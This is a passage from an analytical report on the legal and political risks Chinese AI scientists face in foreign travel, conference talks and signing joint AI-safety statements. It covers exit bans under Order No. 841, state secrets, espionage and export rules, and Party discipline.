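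Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel ban, and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. A summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, adds that the regulators had promised not to interfere in Manus's operations once it had separated from Meta. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that Manus became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge. That suggests the dispute was over, though it does not establish that either man has since left China.

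The Manus case was about the sale of a company, and none of these reports suggests that the founders had said anything officials disliked. It is still relevant to scientists who work abroad, because both men were based in Singapore and Chinese border officers could stop them only once they had answered a summons to Beijing. The legal form of the restriction is not public. It may have been a formal exit ban recorded by the immigration administration, or an instruction that the two men thought it unwise to disobey.

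The third report, from May 2026, concerns employees rather than individual founders. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) describes how leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel abroad. An agency may approve the trip, so this is not necessarily a ban. But even if agencies usually agree, the wait is a practical problem for a researcher invited to a workshop, because the organiser cannot hold a place open indefinitely.

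The reported restrictions on university researchers are older. Bloomberg wrote in May that Beijing had controlled the travel of key people "for years", but neither that story nor 정's summary gives dates, numbers or disciplines. Some of these restrictions may have been the foreign-affairs approval that every public university requires. An AI professor who already goes through that process may notice less change than an engineer at Alibaba.

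Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that China had extended its travel restrictions to the families of certain AI and chip executives, whose spouses and children now need Beijing's approval even for a short trip abroad. According to InternetUA's summary, agencies had recently begun telling start-up founders and heads of strategically important AI companies about wider restrictions. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel. The government reportedly plans to add more people to the list of people affected over time.

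The sources, as summarised, do not explain why the agencies included families. Plausibly, it is because a specialist whose spouse and children are already abroad has less reason to come home. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

Three news organisations with their own sources have given consistent accounts of controls, so some such controls probably exist, but the details are less certain. Bloomberg published both the May and September accounts of the approval system, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier, and neither shows how often agencies refuse approval.

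### What Order No. 841 changes

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841 in July 2026, between the two Bloomberg reports. Many of its 19 articles have little to do with AI research, such as those on warnings about dangerous destinations and rules for visa agents. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), is mostly about travel safety and refers to the exit bans only with the phrase "refines restrictive measures".

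The government was more direct in Chinese. In Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026), officials from the justice ministry, the public security ministry and the immigration administration explained why they wanted stricter management of exits. They mentioned people who go abroad to work in gambling or telephone fraud, some of them tricked into it, and people who leave in breach of the rules and then illegally transfer technology abroad.

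Article 3 of the order requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for leaving or entering China. Immigration officers checking a traveller's identity or reasons may ask questions and demand documents and electronic data, and the traveller must cooperate. If the traveller has supplied false papers or made false statements, officers may refuse to issue a travel document or to let the person leave.

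Anyone who writes an invitation or other supporting document is responsible for its truth and must help officials verify it. Under Article 11, an individual who supplies a false document for someone else's application pays a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan. An organisation pays 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, and the staff directly responsible are also fined.

An honest invitation to an academic conference should cause no problems under these articles. Private dialogues need more care because their organisers sometimes prefer to describe them vaguely. A scientist could be accused of making a false statement if they tell officers that a trip is a holiday and then spend two days at a closed meeting on AI risk, or if their invitation to "academic exchange" leads to talks with former officials. Participants who carry a guest list or a draft joint statement on a laptop may also worry about the power to demand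 electronic data, although the article ties that power to checking identity and travel purposes.

Article 3 does not require the inviter to be inside China for the inviter's duty to apply. In practice, Chinese officials would find it much easier to fine a Chinese university or co-host than a foreign institute.

**Grounds for a ban.** Article 4 gives the authorities three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving.

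| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
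| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another responsible State Council department | No limit stated |

The detention ground will rarely matter to a scientist. It applies only to someone who has already been punished, so the person will at least know about the punishment.

The ground for activity abroad could be used to bar a scientist from leaving China again because of what they did or disclosed at a foreign meeting, but only if the conduct was unlawful and endangered national security and interests. The ban would affect only later trips, and the scientist would discover it when planning the next one. A provincial government needs verification, for example from a Chinese embassy, before using this ground, but a State Council department does not.

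The technology ground is the most relevant to AI researchers and the loosest of the three. A department only has to find that a breach "may" endanger industrial or technological security. It can establish the violation, assess the danger and impose the ban itself, without waiting for a court or another agency to punish the breach first. The article also sets no maximum length for the ban, so a scientist barred on this ground cannot know when it will end, unlike one barred for illegal activity abroad.

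The list of relevant rules is also open-ended. It names export control and the import and export of technology, followed by a word that Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives as "or other regulations". Foreign investment rules, the reported issue in the Manus case, might or might not fall under that phrase.

CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control centre, concludes that Article 4 gives China a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one reported on Manus's chief executive. CISTEC thinks this basis covers threats to national security even when nobody has broken a specific export rule. The technology ground is worded more narrowly and requires a violation. But the parent law already allows State Council departments to bar people who may endanger national security, so CISTEC's conclusion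 may well be right in practice.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to inform the person in writing of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and of how to seek redress. It does not specify whether redress means a complaint to an official body, a lawsuit or both. Song and Guan write that the notice must come before the restriction takes effect, but the article does not require this and sets no deadline for the notice.

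The authority may also say nothing if telling the person could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. This exception could apply to most bans on AI scientists, because two of the three grounds in Article 4 concern national security or the security of technology, and a department that considers a person's travel dangerous can easily argue that explaining why would be dangerous too. Border officers pass on only what the deciding authority has told them to. A scientist might therefore first learn of the ban at the airport and not be told the reason, which would make the decision difficult to appeal.

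### Is the remit narrow or wide?

Lawyers and political scientists have read the order differently. Song and Guan, who advise businesses, stress that it does not create a completely new system of exit approval and that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The technology ground requires both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

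The government has given similar assurances. China.com.cn's *“出境将全面收紧 普通人出境变难”系误读新规* (2026), an article credited to the justice ministry, rejects online claims that travel will become harder for ordinary people. It says citizens with proper reasons, such as tourism, family visits, business or study, can still get documents and travel normally. AP's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, issued a similar reassurance.

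Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore is less reassured. In the AFP story carried by The New Indian Express, he argued that the security and criminal activities covered by the rules "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Analysts quoted there see a "wide remit", and Chong thinks outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only when there are cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thinks the restrictions are meant to signal that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas.

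Chong supported his warning with the case of Min Zin, a US citizen and political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The United States says China held him improperly, and China says he was suspected of breaking its laws. The case shows how much discretion Chinese security officials have, but it is poor evidence about Order No. 841 because Article 4 applies to Chinese citizens and Min Zin is a foreigner. Officials also detained him before the State Council had published the order.

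Song and Guan make the stronger argument about what the order requires. None of its articles tells AI scientists to seek permission before they travel, and each ground in Article 4 depends on something the person has done. Still, the order does add grounds for keeping people in China, as Zhou (2026) observes in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper. Han Kun's lawyers disagree on how many it adds. Chen Cheng, Duan Zhichao and Xie Shipo (2026), in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, count false statements among the new situations in which a citizen may not leave. Song and Guan treat false statements separately, because they lead to a refusal to let the person travel on that application rather than a ban under Article 4.

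Chong is right that much depends on official judgement. The terms "national security and interests", "may endanger" and "other regulations" give a department wide discretion, and Article 6 makes it possible to keep the reasoning secret. A lawyer can tell a client that occupation alone is not grounds for a ban, but the client may not be able to find out whether officials relied on anything else.

If Bloomberg's reports are accurate, agencies already require some people to seek approval to travel because of their work, and some spouses and children to do so because of their family ties. Order No. 841 contains neither requirement, so the approval system must rest on other rules, perhaps unpublished, or simply on the agencies' own authority. The narrow reading can therefore give a misleading impression of how free an AI specialist is to travel, even if it describes the order accurately.

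### Since 15 September

As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any case of a scientist barred under Order No. 841. The report about families came less than two weeks after the order took effect, but it described a requirement to seek approval. Bloomberg's sources had also reported similar controls on specialists months before the order existed.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that officials are using the powers sparingly. Fewer than three months have passed, and people under a ban may not know about it until they try to leave. Those who do know have reasons to keep quiet, especially if they hope the authorities will relent, as officials reportedly planned to do for the founders of Manus. A ban may cause trouble even after it ends. Song and Guan advise people to consider how the record of an earlier restriction might affect a new application.

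Companies may change their behaviour before any case becomes public. Song and Guan list AI researchers among the staff who deserve particular attention, and advise companies to include foreign travel in their export-control checks. They suggest keeping written records, setting clear limits on what each traveller may disclose, and applying stricter controls to core technical staff than to people on routine business. They are mainly concerned with events such as a whole team moving abroad or an engineer joining a foreign competitor, but they also tell companies to ask what information staff will share overseas and whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. A cautious company could ask the same questions about a conference talk and refuse the trip even if no official had asked it to.

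## Which subjects are unsafe to discuss abroad?

Chinese scientists have to work out for themselves which AI subjects are off limits from secrecy and espionage law, export and data rules, and Party discipline, because no single Chinese rule lists them. Most of these rules deal with documents, equipment and data, so they are hard to apply when answering a question from the audience.

### State secrets

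The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024, binds every citizen, including employees of private companies. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024, English translation) lists seven kinds of matter that officials should classify if a leak could harm national security and interests. They include "secrets concerning science and technology", diplomacy, major policy decisions, economic and social development, and anything else that the national secrecy administration decides to add. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets.

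The procedure for classifying information is narrower than the list above suggests. The secrecy administration's 2025 national rules base every classification decision on official lists, so an AI result doesn't become a state secret just because it is important. The list for each field includes a catalogue of secret items, with the level and duration of secrecy and who may know about them. A manager at the institution then uses the list to classify the institution's own material, and the rules call for classifying as little as possible.

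Scientists may not be able to check which subjects are officially listed as secret. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires officials to publish these lists only "within the relevant scope" (Article 15), so a researcher outside that scope may never see the list for their own field. A speaker who recalls a figure during a discussion also can't rely on the mark that a secret document should carry. If an institution is unsure whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides (Article 25). They also decide when investigators suspect a leak (Article 53), so a speaker might get a definite answer only after the talk.

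Private conversation is no safer legally. Article 29 forbids sharing state secrets in private contacts, which would include a dinner at a closed dialogue. A promise not to repeat who said what protects participants from publicity, but it doesn't make disclosing a state secret legal.

Article 36 covers data that become secret when combined. For example, a table of chip counts for every leading Chinese laboratory might be secret even if the count for any one laboratory is not. This example is an inference, as the article does not mention AI.

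People whose posts give them access to secrets must also sign a secrecy pledge and get official approval to leave China. For a period after they leave the post, they may not travel abroad or change jobs in breach of the rules (Articles 43 to 46). A professor with one classified project could fall into this group while spending most of the week on published research, and foreign organisers would have no easy way of knowing.

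Leaks lead to disciplinary action under Article 57, or to prosecution if they amount to a crime. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or individual normally carries five to ten years in prison. The sentence is shorter in minor cases and can be life in the most serious ones.

The law also allows penalties for officials who classify things they shouldn't, if the consequences are serious (Article 58). This should discourage excessive secrecy, but the harm from an unnecessary secret is much harder to notice than the harm from a leak.

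### "Work secrets"

The 2024 revision also added a looser category to the law. Article 64 requires institutions to protect information they produce or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but whose release would have "certain adverse effects".

NPC Observer's comparison of the drafts shows how this wording became vaguer. The October 2023 draft described information that would obstruct an institution's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final version dropped these tests and left the details to separate measures. *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, a note by another American law firm, Winston & Strawn, treats most of the revision as modernisation but calls work secrets "not clearly defined".

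Article 64 applies to state bodies and to institutions that handle state secrets. That would include a public university with classified projects, but may not include a private AI company that has none. The institution seems to decide what to protect, at least until the separate measures settle this. The penalty is also unclear, because none of the twelve violations listed in Article 57 mentions work secrets, though a thirteenth clause covers other breaches of the law.

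Some universities have a similar category of their own. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules use the term "internal matters" for information that is not a state secret but is temporarily unsuitable for release. The university's secrecy committee also approves foreign exchanges.

Work secrets could matter more to experts on AI governance than to engineers. A law professor who advises a ministry may know what is in a draft regulation, which agencies objected to it and when it will come out. Foreign participants in a dialogue hope to learn these details, all of which could plausibly be work secrets even if none is a state secret.

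### Espionage

China's Counter-Espionage Law applies to more than classified material. Article 4 covers stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence for foreign bodies, and a 2023 revision added other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests". The law doesn't define that phrase, and the Ministry of State Security and its local offices have wide discretion in enforcing the law.

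Under China's Counter-Espionage Law, state security authorities can punish espionage that is not serious enough to be a crime with a warning, up to 15 days' detention or a fine, normally of up to 50,000 yuan (Article 54). The Ministry of State Security can also ban a citizen from leaving China if it thinks the person may endanger national security abroad (Article 33).

The courts have taken a similarly broad view of "intelligence". In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined it as matters concerning national security and interests that are not yet public or should not be. It added that a person who passes on unmarked material can still be guilty of providing state secrets if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests.

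Published work is therefore much safer to discuss than unpublished work. Payment could also make an exchange look worse. If a foreign institute pays a scholar's fare and then asks about China's unpublished AI plans, it may consider this normal hospitality, but an investigator could see it as buying information. The definition still requires the material to concern national security and interests, so a paid lecture on a published paper should not meet it.

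According to Zhang, the Yunnan Academy of Social Sciences stressed in 2018 that its scholars had a duty to read the secrecy, national security and counter-espionage laws before travelling or meeting foreigners. A scholar who read them would learn how severe the penalties are, but not whether a particular remark is legal.

### When does a talk become a technology export?

China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item, which can be technology or technical data, to a foreigner. Separate regulations on technology trade cover transfers abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, including technical services. Neither text mentions or exempts conference talks.

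China's commerce ministry has shown that it is willing to treat explaining a technology to foreigners as an export. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare-earth technologies that would have covered providing them to foreigners through exchanges, exhibitions, teaching or consultation. The controls exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain. They never applied to AI, and China suspended them a month later.

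In their advice to companies, Song and Guan raise the question of whether a conversation can count as an export, but don't answer it. On a cautious reading of the rules, explaining a technology comes close to exporting it if the technology is on a control list, the speaker goes beyond what is public, and the listener learns enough to reproduce it. By that test, a keynote on why language models give false answers is no problem, but explaining an unpublished training method to foreign engineers in enough detail for them to reproduce it could be. This test is an inference from the wording of the rules, and the ministry may draw the line elsewhere.

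Since 2020 China's catalogue of restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation based on data analysis and "AI interactive interface technology", such as speech recognition. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The second category might cover chatbots, though the commerce authorities decide this too. Violators can be fined, prosecuted or, under Order No. 841, banned from leaving the country.

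Data rules affect what a speaker carries or shows more than what they say. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad, and government departments draw up the catalogues that define it. In serious cases, regulators can fine an organisation up to 10 million yuan and the staff directly responsible up to 1 million. A researcher is unlikely to have a problem after describing an evaluation in general terms, but might after handing over logs of users' conversations.

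Universities add their own precautions. According to Zhang, scholars may not take documents or hardware containing classified information abroad, and foreign academics may not visit classified projects. Zhang cites 2014 rules from two technical universities, Xidian and Dalian, as examples.

### What Party discipline adds

Secrecy law restricts what information speakers can reveal, but Party members can also get into trouble for expressing opinions about things that are already public.

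The Party's disciplinary regulations, last revised in December 2023, punish members whose words or actions in dealings with foreigners have a very bad political effect and harm the dignity and interests of the Party and the state. The Party removes offenders from any Party posts or puts them on probation, and expels them in serious cases. The regulations also forbid "improper discussion" of the central leadership's major policies. Party organisations and discipline inspectors decide what is improper, and members can appeal only within the Party.

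Suppose a professor tells a conference in London that China's rules on generative AI are confused and unworkable. The rules are public, so the professor hasn't leaked or exported anything. But if the professor is a Party member, an inspector could treat the remark as improper discussion, especially if a foreign newspaper quotes it.

Zhang traces the Party's rules on foreign contacts to the 1981 code of conduct, which was meant to prevent corruption, leaks, and the voicing of opinions that might damage China's image. The Party gradually wrote these aims into its disciplinary rules. In practice, Zhang writes, the rules are "highly fluid and contextual", so a remark that goes unnoticed one year may cause trouble the next.

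Scientists outside the Party do not face expulsion, but staff rules at public institutions still penalise employees for harming the nation's honour or interests.

### Leaks and wrong opinions

Chinese institutions worry that natural scientists will leak information and that social scientists will express the wrong opinions, because the state wants different things from each group's foreign contacts. According to Zhang, the state expects exchanges in science and engineering to bring useful knowledge into China, and social scientists to present Chinese views abroad. Zhang cites several Chinese commentators who describe international conferences as a battleground of narratives.

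Social scientists also face more checks on their opinions at home. Zhang notes that in 2016 the education ministry issued guidelines for assessing academics partly on whether they follow the Party's narratives.

AI governance raises both worries. For example, a proposal might require developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A Chinese expert discussing whether the threshold is sensible may need to say how much computing power Chinese companies use, which could be a leak. Discussing whether registration works may also require criticising China's own registration system, which could depart from the official narrative. A computer scientist may be well prepared to avoid the leak but not notice the political problem.

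### The conference withdrawals of 2022

The Association for Asian Studies held its annual conference in Honolulu in March 2022, with some panels online. Four people with direct knowledge told NPR that at least five scholars in China were prevented from taking part (*China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences*). They said security officers and education officials had intervened, citing the rule that scholars need their university's permission to attend an international event, even online.

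University administrators told the scholars on one panel to cancel their presentations. The scholars emailed the other participants to withdraw for "medical reasons" and said they hoped to return in less sensitive times. In another case, police questioned a scholar at home for hours after the scholar presented a paper online, partly because they considered the paper's title "incorrect". NPR reviewed the paper and found nothing about the subjects that normally worry the authorities, such as human rights, Tibet, Xinjiang or Hong Kong.

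The case shows that officials can suddenly start enforcing a rule they have mostly ignored. The permission rule had covered online events since September 2020, but NPR reported that universities had not enforced it extensively until this conference. The scholar who expected Peking University to apply its version flexibly may have been right for the first year and a half.

The case also shows that scholars cannot rely on avoiding a few famous topics, since the police objected to the title of a paper on a subject that had seemed safe. The "medical reasons" are a warning to organisers that they may record a forced withdrawal as an illness.

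Chinese officials would not necessarily treat AI researchers the same way. The scholars worked on Asia, many of them probably on China itself, where the state cares most about the narrative. Officials may also have objected to the association as much as to the papers, because it was already in conflict with Beijing. In March 2021 the foreign ministry had sanctioned Joanne Smith Finley, a member of one of the association's councils, over her research on Xinjiang, days after she organised two panels on the region for its conference.

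The number of scholars is small. NPR's sources were anonymous, though they had direct knowledge and NPR had seen one of the papers. Nobody has established how many scholars in China took part without difficulty.

The press reports about AI specialists mostly concern travel, and none describes a scientist being punished for a talk on AI safety. A machine-learning researcher presenting a published method faces much less political risk than a historian of modern China, while a scholar of Chinese AI policy faces risk closer to the historian's.

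### How exposed are different AI subjects?

The table grades five groups of subjects by how likely they are to cause trouble for a speaker from China. The grades are inferences from the rules and cases, and the last column shows what supports them.

| Subject | Exposure | Main worry | Support for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risks and published safety methods | Low | A shift from science to policy | Chinese researchers take part openly |
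| Evaluation results for named models | Medium, and higher for weapons or hacking | Weaknesses in Chinese products, political content | Studies of cooperation between rivals |
| Compute, chips and unpublished capabilities | High | Leaks and technology export | Legal texts and anonymous reports of official fears |
| Military AI and nuclear command | High beyond official positions | Military secrets and foreign policy | Legal texts |
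| Surveillance, Xinjiang and Taiwan | Very high | Departure from the official narrative | Cases in other fields |

Chinese researchers openly discuss general AI risks and published methods with foreign colleagues. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists staff of Shanghai AI Lab and of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two Chinese institutions presumably did not consider these subjects too dangerous, but the list does not show what their staff felt free to say.

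*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) helps explain why some technical subjects are easier to discuss than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged research on verification and shared protocols to be less risky than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

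Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. The claim can be limited to facts both sides know, so the check need not reveal anything new. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record existing knowledge. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that protocols can become more political than ordinary research, because states use standards to promote their interests.

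In the other study, Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents and found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. A Chinese scientist speaking on these subjects can cite matching Chinese standards, which should make it harder to accuse the speaker of repeating a foreign position.

Neither study tested what Chinese officials tolerate. Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rival states in general, and the documents in the other study date from 2024 or earlier. A university's Party secretary can dislike a subject even if discussing it doesn't harm national security.

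Even safety methods can have commercial or military value. Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs* that training a model on human feedback makes it safer but also more useful, including to a rival. They consider it less risky to share methods for detecting unusual behaviour or for stopping a system from seeking excessive influence. A speaker gives away very little by explaining a method that is already published.

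The risk of discussing evaluation results abroad depends on what the evaluation measured. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in comparing how often models produce false or biased answers. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is more sensitive, because the testers may have to share knowledge about attacks. They may also reveal ways to get the best performance from a model. Developers later built one such method, a simple prompt asking the model to "think step by step", into their products.

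Naming a Chinese model adds a risk that neither study examines. If a speaker's slide shows that a Chinese model helps with dangerous chemistry more often than its American competitors, a foreign newspaper could turn it into a story about unsafe Chinese AI. That would upset the developer and might upset officials. Results the developer has already published are safer to repeat.

Chinese evaluations can also be politically delicate because of what they include. Siddiqui and colleagues found that they focus more on politically sensitive content than American ones do. CAICT's tests grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". A researcher who presents the full results abroad may therefore have to explain which political answers count as failures.

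Official positions can also change during drafting. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee referred to the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A speaker who had cited the first version as China's position would have been out of date within months.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend leaving evaluations related to national security to talks between governments. This would also suit Chinese scientists, because officials can decide what to disclose, while a professor has to guess what is allowed. But scientists would then have less to say about some of the gravest risks, and official talks have been rare.

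**Compute, chips and unpublished capabilities** come closest to what secrecy and export rules are meant to protect. They also come closest to the information that officials reportedly feared would leak when they advised AI experts to avoid the United States.

A speaker can reveal sensitive information without meaning to. Guest and Williams give the example of participants who discuss which research areas their countries or companies are investing in, and so reveal something about their capabilities. Some participants may also disclose information deliberately in the hope of building trust. The organisers might welcome this, but the speaker's government would probably consider it a leak.

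Chips are also part of a political dispute, so a Chinese engineer who discusses them abroad could cause trouble for their employer. If the engineer says that a shortage of American chips delayed a model, US officials learn that their export controls are working. If the engineer says the controls made no difference, people will ask where the chips came from.

Verification is more delicate to discuss than its low grade suggests. Scientists can fairly safely discuss in principle how two countries might check each other's use of computing power. But Bucknall and colleagues note that developing the hardware for these checks may require detailed knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors at a data centre might learn about its security systems. A Chinese scientist could therefore present a mathematical method for such checks with little risk, then have to stop when somebody asks how it would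 work in a particular Chinese data centre.

**Military AI and nuclear command.** The Central Military Commission, not the civilian secrecy administration, decides what counts as a military secret. A university's international office probably can't judge what a speaker may say about a weapon or command system, so the cautious choice is to avoid the subject.

Speakers have some freedom to discuss positions their government has stated officially. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese scholar can repeat that and discuss why it matters. Explaining which Chinese systems already use AI, or how close any of them come to nuclear command, would be far more dangerous. Questions about what "human control" should mean in practice fall between the two, and a scholar who answers them may seem to be making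 foreign policy. Retired officials and scholars with government connections are better placed to answer because they are more likely to know what they can safely say.

**Surveillance, Xinjiang and Taiwan.** The danger comes mainly from the narrative a speaker presents, even if every fact in it is public. The sanctions on Smith Finley show how strongly Beijing reacts to research on Xinjiang, although she is a foreign academic, so they are not direct evidence of the penalty a Chinese citizen would face. A computer scientist can probably present a new face recognition method without difficulty, but a question about police using it on Uyghurs would turn the technical session into one on human rights.

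Taiwan can come up in almost any discussion of AI hardware because factories there make many of the most advanced chips. A speaker from the mainland would make a political mistake by showing a slide that lists Taiwan among the "countries" in the supply chain, and might make one by writing a co-author's affiliation the wrong way. Neither mistake reveals a secret, and a foreign colleague preparing the slides might not notice either one.

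## What does a scientist risk by signing a joint statement?

A scientist who signs a joint statement can't change the wording afterwards, whereas a speaker who lists Taiwan as a country on a slide can apologise and correct it the same day. Anyone can find the statement with a search engine years later, and its other signatories may include people whose views the scientist has never checked.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, lists its Chinese signatories alongside people and groups that are politically awkward for them. Its prominent supporters include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, as well as Zeng Yi. They also include the head of Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group that often criticises Beijing, and Audrey Tang, who is listed as "Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador and First Digital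 Minister" although Beijing does not accept that Taiwan can have ambassadors. The supporting organisations include both the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Taiwan AI Labs & Foundation.

The Chinese signatories may not have known who else would sign, and the campaign still accepts new names. But Zhang's and Zeng's names had already appeared with Tang's on the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and that evidently didn't deter them from signing again.

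The text published with a statement can also change after a scientist signs it. The red-lines campaign has updated the questions and answers beside its list with events from 2026. There, it gives a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring as an example of a possible red line. It also suggests that a "coalition of the willing", perhaps drawn from countries in a G7 process, could take the lead. The campaign warns that these answers may not match every signatory's views, but a critic in Beijing could easily quote them without the warning.

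Organisers also reuse old signatures. The campaign cites the statement that scientists signed at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing as evidence of existing support for red lines, so those scientists now, in effect, support a campaign that did not exist when they signed.

Readers may also take a scientist's personal signature for China's position, especially as organisers advertise the signatories' nationality. The first IDAIS statement appeared under the headline *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on the website of CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Similarly, the Chinese state media outlet Xinhua Silk Road described Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and his young colleagues as having a mission to present "China's solutions to the world", and gave his part in the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice as an example. A scientist whom the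 state presents this way has more to lose by signing a statement the state dislikes.

### Do any rules cover signing?

Nankai's travel rules cover the trip but not the text a professor signs there. Two other documents come closer to covering joint statements, though neither mentions statements on AI. Travellers from Changzhou University pledge not to join protest petitions with a political purpose, and an official who disliked a call to ban a technology could perhaps describe it as one. The 2023 penalty rules for public institutions cover harm to the nation's honour or interests, and declarations against Party leadership.

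It is unclear whether any ministry or university has a specific rule on signing joint statements. Peking University's 2020 notice on webinars relied on higher-level documents that it did not name, so a rule could exist without being public.

A scientist who signs online may not go through the approval process. Supporters of the red-lines call fill in a web form and confirm by email. They don't need an invitation or a passport, and they don't attend a meeting, so it is not obvious which university form would apply. This gives scientists more freedom but less protection, because they have nobody to share the blame with. A professor who signs a statement on an approved trip can at least point to the officials who approved the trip.

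### What would officials compare a text with?

An official who wanted to know whether a statement was acceptable would probably start with China's own published positions.

The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It requires that AI remain under human control and supports United Nations discussions on an international body to govern it. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

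The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) adds more on safety, such as risk testing, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. It makes the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries and calls for fewer technology barriers. It also encourages think tanks and international forums to create platforms where researchers, developers and government departments can keep talking about technology and policy. A professor can cite this clause when a cautious administrator asks why they need to attend a dialogue.

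China set out its 2026 position in several documents. The most authoritative is Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He repeated the points about the UN and human control, asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an action plan the same day. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

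Xi's remark about loss of control matters to scientists who had already signed statements about it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls it his first known mention of this risk for AI specifically. A scientist who signed a warning about uncontrollable AI in 2023 did so before Xi was known to have raised the risk, and is now much closer to the official line. On another subject, the official line could move away from a statement that a scientist has already signed, and the signature would remain on record.

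Sixteen Chinese scientific associations, including the China Computer Federation, also published a joint initiative of their own in April 2026, which CAST announced. *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it warns of loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape". These warnings are familiar from Western writing on AI safety, but the initiative combines them with support for equal rights for all countries and a UN body, and with opposition to "technological hegemony". It is a good model for scientists who want to write about extreme risks without causing offence.

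### Wording that causes trouble, and wording that helps

A statement endorsing American export controls is probably the most dangerous kind a Chinese scientist could sign. The scientist would be publicly supporting a policy that hurts Chinese companies and that Beijing has effectively opposed. The red-lines call and the extinction-risk statement do not mention export controls.

How easily a scientist can defend a demand to halt AI development depends on whom it would stop. Such a demand conflicts with the equal right to develop AI, particularly if it would preserve the lead of the countries that are ahead. A halt that binds those countries first is easier to defend.

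A joint statement draws the kind of ideological line that the 2023 initiative opposes if it asks democracies to lead on AI or to share safety research only with each other, or if it proposes a club of "like-minded" countries that excludes China. The phrase "democratic values" is not a problem by itself, because the initiative counts democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values".

A statement is safer to sign if it refers to the UN, equal rights or developing countries, because signatories can then quote official documents in their defence. "Human control" may be the most useful phrase, partly because Chinese and American scientists can both sign a statement containing it even if their governments interpret it differently. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's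 speech is enough to show that China's leaders, like many Western safety researchers, worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

### What Chinese scientists have signed

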